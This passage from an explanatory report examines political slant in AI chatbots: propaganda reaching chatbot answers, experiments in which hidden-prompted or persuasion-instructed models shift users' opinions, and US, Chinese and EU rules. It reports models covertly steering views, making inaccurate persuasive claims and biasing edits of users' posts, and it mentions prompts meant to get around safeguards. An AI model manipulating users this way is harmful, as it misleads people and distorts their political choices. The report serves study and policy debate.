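Someone who read only the summaries would miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express praise and criticism in different ways, some of which are easier to lose in a summary. The difference was largest in Edge, which toned down 53 per cent of right-leaning articles and 34 per cent of left-leaning ones. The two rates were almost equal in Chrome and Comet.

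The summaries were also fairly accurate. On average, the source article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The rest were impossible to check against the article.

These results are compatible with the audits of election answers, because a browser summarises a page the reader chose, while a search chatbot chooses the pages itself. Neutral wording would not have fixed the answer about McCann, since the Beacon had no stories about his opponent.

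### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about chatbots' sources concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish posts from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels. By November 2026, it had published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). Few people read the sites directly; one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month in early 2025. This low readership led several research groups to suspect that the network's real audience was search engines and AI models.

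For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. Each chatbot received three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that presupposed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34 per cent repeated the claim, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent did neither.

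The app Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine, but when asked why the country's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned it, six chatbots repeated the claim that he had.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in April 2025. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim.

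All 34 citations came from very specific prompts, either NewsGuard's or new ones that closely matched Pravda stories, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If only Pravda has written about an invented laboratory in Armenia, a search for that laboratory will return Pravda's story. They see little sign of "grooming", a deliberate and successful effort to plant material in what chatbots learn or retrieve.

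### Why the rates differ

The prompts account for at least part of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written to elicit misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around safeguards. A chatbot that repeated the claims in response to all of those prompts and no others would score 33 per cent. NewsGuard published overall percentages, so readers cannot tell how much each kind of prompt contributed.

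The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules put answers that call a claim misinformation in the "debunk" category, so the disagreement may be over answers with milder warnings.

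A chatbot can also repeat a false claim without citing Pravda. In NewsGuard's study, only 56 of the 450 answers, or 12 per cent, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and some of those answers debunked the claim. The two studies' citation rates are fairly close, at 12 and 8 per cent, even though their headline figures are far apart.

Later tests show how much the choice of questions matters. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. GDI instead chose topics because they were data voids. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a third test, in which the British think tank Demos used extreme claims from a fake Russian human rights group.

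| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, some with prompts designed to elicit them | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, both broad and very specific | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Thousands of questions based on propaganda | Under 10% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 extreme claims from one group | 16.6% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |

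The tests used different models and definitions, so the table is not a ranking. GDI's 70 per cent, for instance, includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent for Mistral Large. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers.

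Greene and Shapiro's figure probably best reflects what most people see, because their sample is by far the largest. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The GDI result shows that the risk can still be high for someone who asks about an obscure claim, perhaps after seeing it on social media.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. Pravda republishes material whether or not Western media cover the subject, so Alyukov and colleagues doubt that it targets voids. But a network that republishes nearly everything will fill many voids anyway, and a propagandist can create one by inventing an event. GDI's researchers tested Mistral eight times on the claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. The answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

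### Blocking sites and cleaning training data

Blocking known propaganda sites from a chatbot's search results may not keep their claims out of its answers, because other pages can repeat them. GDI tested this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. Claude still agreed with the disputed claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is small.

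Material in training data is harder to remove because a developer may have to retrain the model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny part of the billions in the archive, and developers filter the archive before training.

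DFRLab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B had memorised Pravda articles, because most were published after the model's training data ended. The model did reproduce a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. The evidence on Pravda so far is therefore mainly about what chatbots retrieve.

The way a propaganda site is built affects whether its articles get into Common Crawl's archive. Pravda's sites allow crawlers and provide a list of their pages. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, loads most of its articles with a script that Common Crawl does not run, so the archive saved empty pages.

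### When publishers block AI crawlers

Unlike Pravda, many reputable publishers block AI crawlers. They may want payment or fear losing readers, but blocking can also change the mix of sources that remains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that neutral outlets block OpenAI's crawler far more often than partisan ones. As a rough illustration using their rates, suppose outlets publish 100 articles about a Senate race, and those that block the crawler publish as much as those that don't.

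| Outlets | Articles published | Articles still available | Share of those available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| Left-leaning | 20 | 16 | 26% |
| Right-leaning | 20 | 19 | 32% |

Neutral outlets wrote most of the articles but fewer than half of those the crawler can collect. Even if a model tends to cite well-known newspapers, it can't cite them when their pages are missing. Blocking crawlers could also create data voids, particularly in local politics, where one newspaper may be the only independent source and partisan sites may allow crawlers.

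This is a prediction, not a measurement of chatbots' answers. Crawlers can ignore a publisher's instructions not to crawl its site, and AI companies can buy access to articles. The election audits found more citations of left-leaning sites, even though right-leaning outlets block crawlers least. The number of articles each side publishes may therefore matter more than blocking.

The effect also depends on which crawler a publisher blocks. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and for search. A newspaper that blocks only the training crawler can keep its articles out of future training data and still let ChatGPT find and cite them. If it blocks both, a voter who asks ChatGPT about a local race may get an answer based on material from the candidates' supporters instead.

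## Experiments on what slanted models do to readers

Researchers have studied whether readers notice a chatbot's slant, whether it changes their views, and whether the change lasts. Readers can notice a slant and still be influenced by it.

### Who notices the slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, measured slant as readers see it. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 ratings.

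*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. Average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models did not differ significantly from neutral.

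The researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance. People found the resulting answers less biased, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. Republicans' interest in using the models rose only "modestly", according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

These ratings measure perceived slant, and Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer can seem slanted and a wrong one can seem neutral. Participants in the study also had instructions to look for slant and a second answer for comparison. People who use a chatbot for other purposes see one answer at a time, and in experiments in that setting, many missed even a deliberate bias.

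### Conversations about Biden and Trump

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested the slant that ordinary chatbots already had. They recruited 935 registered US voters before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race. Of these, 695 exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Biden and Donald Trump. The prompts did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three models' answers favoured Biden. The other 240 voters, the control group, wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot.

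Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points, and his lead in votes grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The second change looks much larger because the researchers counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. About 24 per cent of the people who had been exactly neutral moved towards Biden, while only 4 per cent of those who had supported Trump stopped doing so.

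The comparison with the control group gives a better estimate of the effect. Talking to GPT-4 raised Biden's share by 2.3 points, talking to Claude by 1.7, and talking to Llama by 1.5. If a stronger slant simply had a larger effect, the order would be reversed, because Llama's answers favoured Biden the most and GPT-4's the least. The differences between the models are small enough to be due to chance. Some Trump supporters also reacted against openly pro-Biden answers and became firmer in their support for Trump.

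Potter and colleagues had no neutral or pro-Trump chatbot for comparison, so they can't say which part of the conversation moved people. They also describe the control group as additional data, so participants may not have been randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025), voters who discussed a policy issue with a randomly assigned model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. Interest in politics and familiarity with chatbots made no detectable difference to this shift.

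### Deliberately biased chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of slant by varying it on purpose. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The versions differed only in their hidden instructions, and the group with the neutral version served as the control. None of the participants knew that the chatbot might be biased.

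In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and then submitted a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot took the opposite side from their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
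|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's bias, and four differed significantly from those in the control group. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so this task mostly tests the effect of advice.

In the other task, people used the chatbot more like a search engine to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. On topics that liberals usually support, people in both parties who used the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of a more conservative change of opinion compared with the control group. The liberal chatbot had no measurable effect on those topics, apparently because the supposedly neutral version also moved people to the left.

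About 54 per cent of participants who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they changed their answers about as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave some protection. People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their answers slightly less on a few measures, though other differences between them and the rest might explain this.

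Fisher and colleagues also found that all three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority. But the conservative chatbot talked more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. A reader who watches for pushy language would therefore miss much of the difference.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without conversing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, as a control group. The others saw suggested continuations of their sentences in grey text, generated by a version of GPT-3 with hidden prompts to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

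People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. Accepting its text to finish quickly does not fully explain this, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect remained, though smaller, among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

Participants' opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those whose assistant had praised social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The assistant that criticised social media shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with their assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

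Jakesch and colleagues chose a mild topic and a strong bias, which probably made the effect easier to find. A larger experiment from a team that again included Mor Naaman of Cornell University used more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Asia Business Daily's *User Attitudes Tend to Align with AI’s Perspective* reports that there were 2,582 participants. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text.

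*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how that could happen. The writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. This account resembles slant by selection in news, though the study was not designed to prove causation.

### Models with instructions to persuade

Two much larger trials from 2025 tested models prompted to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

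The average effect was 9.4 points. Instructing the model to use many facts and a lot of evidence worked better than instructing it to use storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, but that about 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

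Conversation was also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. An outlet's chatbot might therefore influence readers more than a short editorial with the same stance, although these messages came from an AI rather than a newspaper readers knew.

In the other trial, published in Nature, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). People who had opposed the candidate moved the most. Experiments in Canada and Poland had similar results, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

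*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

A model instructed to persuade differs from one with a background slant in several ways. It argues for one side in every message and selects facts to support that side. A slanted model may answer many questions evenly, and users can ask it for the other side. Participants in the Nature trial also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, while ordinary users get no such warning. A campaign's chatbot may face a rival campaign's chatbot, but a slant shared by many popular models moves people in the same direction.

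The Nature trial's 2 to 3 points can't be compared directly with the 1.5 to 2.3 points that Potter and colleagues found without any instruction to persuade, because the two experiments used different candidates, models and control groups. The margins of error in the smaller experiment are also about 1.4 points either way. The similar results therefore don't show that a background slant is nearly as powerful as deliberate persuasion. The 9.4 points in the British trial aren't comparable with either result, because people hold weaker views on many policies than on presidential candidates.

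Researchers checked the accuracy of the claims in both large trials, but David Rand, a senior author on both, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

### How much remains after a month

Some of the change in opinion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first study a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the Nature trial, about a third remained after the same interval. At those rates, an opinion that moved 9 points would still be 3 or 4 points from where it started.

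Those figures come from models that tried to persuade. Potter et al., Fisher et al. and Jakesch et al. measured opinions only in the same session, so their experiments can't show whether the effect of a background slant fades faster. Repeated use could keep renewing the effect, but users could also learn a chatbot's leanings and start to discount them.

### When a warning helps

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot more if they hear that it is biased. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of messages.

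Before the conversation, a control group saw a blank screen. A second group read a general warning that AI can be biased. A third read that the chatbot's training data favoured the party they opposed. A fourth read a similar warning that added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

In the control group, agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning reduced this drop by 28 per cent, to 0.86 points, and the milder party warning reduced it by 23 per cent. Both worked significantly better than the general warning. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so loss of interest does not seem to explain their resistance.

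Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, and in this experiment the warning did harm because people kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A warning makes people more sceptical of a chatbot whether or not its answer is right. This one also reduced their trust in AI generally.

Warnings failed in the larger co-writing experiment. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers cautioned people before and after the task and "nothing helped". The type of warning may explain the difference, because people who learn that a chatbot favours the opposing party have a reason to argue with it. The setting may also matter, because people can argue back in a conversation but not with a suggested sentence.

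### Small edits across a social network

A biased writing tool also affects people who never use it, because they read what its users post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the edited version's.

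The edits usually pushed posts in a consistent direction, such as towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases. A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately with the direction of its edits (0.41). On atheism, the models' stated opinion was positive, but their edits made people's posts more negative.

Not all of this is a left-right slant. When Google's Gemma 3 rewrote Twitter posts to improve them, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general tendency to make posts sound more positive could explain part of that result.

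Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when many people read edited posts. At each step, every user's opinion becomes a mixture:

New opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts the user reads

λ measures stubbornness, and the average gives more weight to people who influence the user more. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post in the same way:

Edited opinion = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

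ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls posts, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. Readers move towards the edited posts and then write new ones from their changed positions, which the AI edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

Long-run shift = shift from one edit × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Suppose the average opinion is 0.45, ν is 0.70 and m is 0.8. One round of editing raises the average post by 0.05, to 0.50. With λ at 0.3, the fraction is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so the average opinion ends at about 0.53.

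The team also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits based on Gemma's. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the shift from one edit. In the formula, this multiplier is always below (1 − λ) / λ, which is about 2.3 when λ is 0.3. A very large multiplier therefore requires people who hold their original opinions weakly.

No human readers took part, and the simulated ones take every edited post at face value. Real readers may discount text that sounds machine-written, and they also hear from people and news outlets that no AI has edited. The simulation shows how a small bias could grow, but it can't predict how much public opinion would move.

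The same researchers audited a feature on X that has Grok explain other people's posts. They used 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against, and collected 1,170 of Grok's claims. Grok supported the anti-abortion posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than the abortion-rights posts. The bias largely disappeared without the line in X's published instructions that asks for "based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. That line doesn't mention abortion, so reading the instructions would not have been enough to predict its effect.

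### Months with one outlet's chatbot

Most of these experiments involved a single short session with a chatbot the researchers had chosen. None followed people who used a slanted tool for months, and none used a model tuned to one outlet's stance. The audit of ChatGPT's personalised answers before the 2026 midterms used people's own accounts but did not measure their opinions afterwards.

An outlet's chatbot could have more or less influence than the chatbots in these experiments, because readers would choose it, often since they already agree with the outlet, and would know whose views to expect. They might trust it more for that reason. Hall has suggested that companies could offer models with different political views to give people a choice, but he also asks whether it is good for people to use an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

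The left-leaning paper that opposes fuel subsidies could test this with subscribers who volunteer. Researchers would randomly assign each volunteer either a chatbot tuned to the paper's editorials or one that answers from the same articles without taking a side. They would ask both groups about 20 or 30 issues at the start, after six months and some months after the trial ends. Fuel subsidies would be especially useful to ask about, because readers who turned against them would be unlikely to have got the idea from other left-leaning sources. A third group could use the tuned chatbot with a sentence in each answer stating the paper's position, to test whether disclosure weakens the effect or makes readers trust the answer more.

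## What governments require and developers promise

The United States, China and the European Union all have rules that affect the political slant of chatbots. The US rules govern which models federal agencies buy. China's rules limit what any public chatbot may write, and the EU's mostly require companies to disclose that they are using AI.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

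The order binds agencies and affects developers only through their government contracts. It does not limit how partisan a company can make its model if the company sells nothing to the government.

Even for federal contractors, the neutrality principle has a large exception. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, the exception would let an agency buy an openly conservative or progressive model, although the same principle calls for nonpartisan tools. The rule also covers only intentional slant, so a slant that a model picked up from web text would not clearly break it.

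The White House Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. None of these has to include a test of political slant.

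An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps for a chatbot that serves the public, can also ask for system prompts and the results of tests with matched political prompts. It can ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government, and what a reseller added through fine-tuning. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract and, under the order, must then pay for the model's removal. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

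Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a contract clause in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, published two drafts before its current clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the drafts.

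| Text | What it requires on neutrality |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan judgements, unless the user requests them or can readily see them |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the order's principles |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers that do not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
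| GSA draft, June 2026 | A duty to ensure that the model follows the principles, covering training data, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order in that it covers a model's default behavior, whatever the developer intended. A slant acquired in pretraining could therefore violate the clause.

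Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the GSA's June draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause no longer bans partisan judgements. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

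The policy continues despite the GSA's retreat, because the executive order remains in force. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October tells purchasing staff that compliance is mandatory and gives them contract templates they can adapt. A developer that sells to several departments may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

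### China's content rules

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer it to the public on the mainland. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Accurate criticism of the government could fall under some of these bans.

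The measures also require companies to use training data from lawful sources and to write rules for the workers who label it. If a model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the incident. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. Under the US guidance, by contrast, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can.

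Both governments ask for objectivity. The Chinese measures require companies to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and the US order tells developers to prioritise objectivity. The word therefore does little to define an acceptable answer unless the rule also explains who judges answers and how.

Rules this broad can become stricter in practice without any change in wording. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* relays an example from Alex Colville of the China Media Project. An early 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model listed China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail, but an update a few months later gave less information and defended the official position more firmly. One example cannot establish a trend, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons for the change.

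The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a technical standard that sets basic safety requirements for generative AI, took effect in November 2025. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that published an English translation, considers it unclear how far the state can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A draft standard on training data, also translated by CSET, lists violations of the Core Socialist Values first among the main risks.

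In September 2026, China's internet regulator said that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator also said that the developers of chatbots including Doubao and Qwen had tightened their review of training data and answers. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, so the total does not measure political censorship. Since September 2025, China has also required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded labels.

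The measures do not cover models that a company offers only outside mainland China. But a developer that sells in both markets has little reason to train a second model with a different political slant.

### The EU's disclosure duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) does not require political neutrality. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most of its labelling duties since August 2026. A chatbot must disclose that it is an AI unless that is obvious, and generated text must carry a mark that computers can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it.

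Newspapers are exempt from that last duty if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore have a tuned model draft an editorial in its voice without telling readers. A newspaper's chatbot answers without an editor, so it must identify itself as AI, but it does not have to disclose its political stance.

Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data, including the largest web domains they collected from. The summary could reveal heavy use of state media websites, but not official wording that has spread to other sites.

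Another gap affects products built on Chinese models. Colville warned in the Global Voices article that adopting DeepSeek abroad could spread China's domestic controls, and his team later found in tests that models from ten companies contained official narratives. The Act exempts most free, open-source models from the duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. A company that tunes such a model usually takes on a model developer's duties only if the tuning uses more than about a third of the original computing power, and LoRA uses far less. A European customer may therefore know that a product uses AI without learning which political positions came with the base model.

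The three sets of rules can treat the same product very differently.

| Product | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's openly partisan chatbot | The order applies only if an agency buys it | Illegal if its answers break the content rules | Legal if it identifies itself as AI |
| A general assistant with a hidden partisan instruction | Agencies should not buy it | Depends largely on which side the instruction favours | The labelling duties do not cover the instruction |
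| A product tuned from an unnamed Chinese model | Agencies can ask about foreign development and later changes | The usual content rules apply | The seller may not have to describe its tuning |

### What developers promise

OpenAI aims to keep ChatGPT objective by default, "with the user in control". It does not count a one-sided answer as biased if the user asked for one, so a user can request a partisan editorial. ChatGPT may match the tone of a question, but its reasoning, facts and range of views should stay neutral.

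Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar default. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to argue for positions it does not hold. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits, so a newspaper could in principle have Claude write from a partisan stance.

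When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it promised to work towards models that can explain both sides of a contentious issue. xAI publishes Grok's instructions. Companies can change these promises and instructions whenever they like, but publishing them gives outsiders a standard to test the models against.

It matters whether the user or a business asks for the slant. Someone who asks for a conservative essay knows what to expect, but a reader cannot see a business's instructions in the system prompt. OpenAI's definition of bias covers only what the user requests, so it does not settle whether a newspaper may choose a slant for its readers. The US order's exception suggests it would be reasonable to test whether the reader asked for the slant or can easily find out about it.

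### Can anyone define neutrality?

Critics of neutrality mandates argue that politics has no neutral point, so a government that requires neutrality will end up choosing which position counts as neutral. The US order gives them some support, because it lists "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI models and calls DEI a threat to reliable AI. Americans disagree about how much systemic racism explains, so treating the concept as a distortion takes a side in that dispute.

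All three examples of biased AI in the order also concern race or gender and match conservative complaints. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. That was a real fault, but the order does not mention that Grok had praised Hitler earlier the same month.

Supporters of testing reply that testers can detect uneven treatment without locating a political centre or deciding which policy is better. They can compare a model's responses to matched requests from opposing sides, such as Anthropic's prompt pairs.

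The Energy Department's contract clause bars a model's answers from promoting or disadvantaging any side unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost. The government can withhold payment if the problem continues.

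Somebody still has to choose the prompts, however, and under this clause the government defines the test sets. Some requests are hard to match because the evidence favours one side. An accurate answer about whether tax cuts pay for themselves will disadvantage people who believe they do. The clause requires both accuracy and neutrality without specifying which takes priority. OpenAI's definition is better here because it does not count disagreeing with a user about facts as dismissing their political view.

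Matched prompts can therefore provide good evidence of uneven treatment, but they cannot prove that a model is neutral on every subject. They are more convincing if outsiders can inspect them. Under the GSA's June draft, the government could keep its tests secret unless it used the results against a contractor. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass, but it hides unfair questions. The government could avoid both problems by writing new questions for each round and publishing them afterwards.

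### The free-speech objection

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she worries that officials could call content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the developer, as Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a research and advocacy group, considers the October clause much better than the drafts but thinks an official could still use its broad wording on accuracy and objectivity to pressure a company.

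The usual defence is that the government is acting as a customer. An agency that needs a neutral research assistant does not have to buy Gab's Arya, and Gab can still offer it to everyone else. The US Constitution gives the government more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what people publish.

The government's freedom to attach conditions to its spending has limits. In a 2013 case about HIV and AIDS work, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt its view of prostitution in return for funding. A rule that covers only the model an agency receives is therefore easier to defend than one that punishes a company for its public chatbot. Courts have not settled how far free-speech protections apply to a model's answers.

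The distinction may be hard to maintain because developers often sell one model to many customers. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) calls the government the technology industry's biggest buyer and warns that companies will have to weigh content decisions against the administration's whims. A company might change its public model to protect a federal contract, even though the order does not require it. Brookings saw a noticeable shift only in Grok, so there is little evidence yet that companies have widely done this. A separate system prompt for government users would reduce the risk.

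China's rules raise a more serious free-speech problem because they apply to every chatbot offered to the public, so a developer cannot avoid them by giving up government contracts. Foreign companies may offer Chinese users dissenting answers, but the rules allow the authorities to use technical means against foreign services that violate them.

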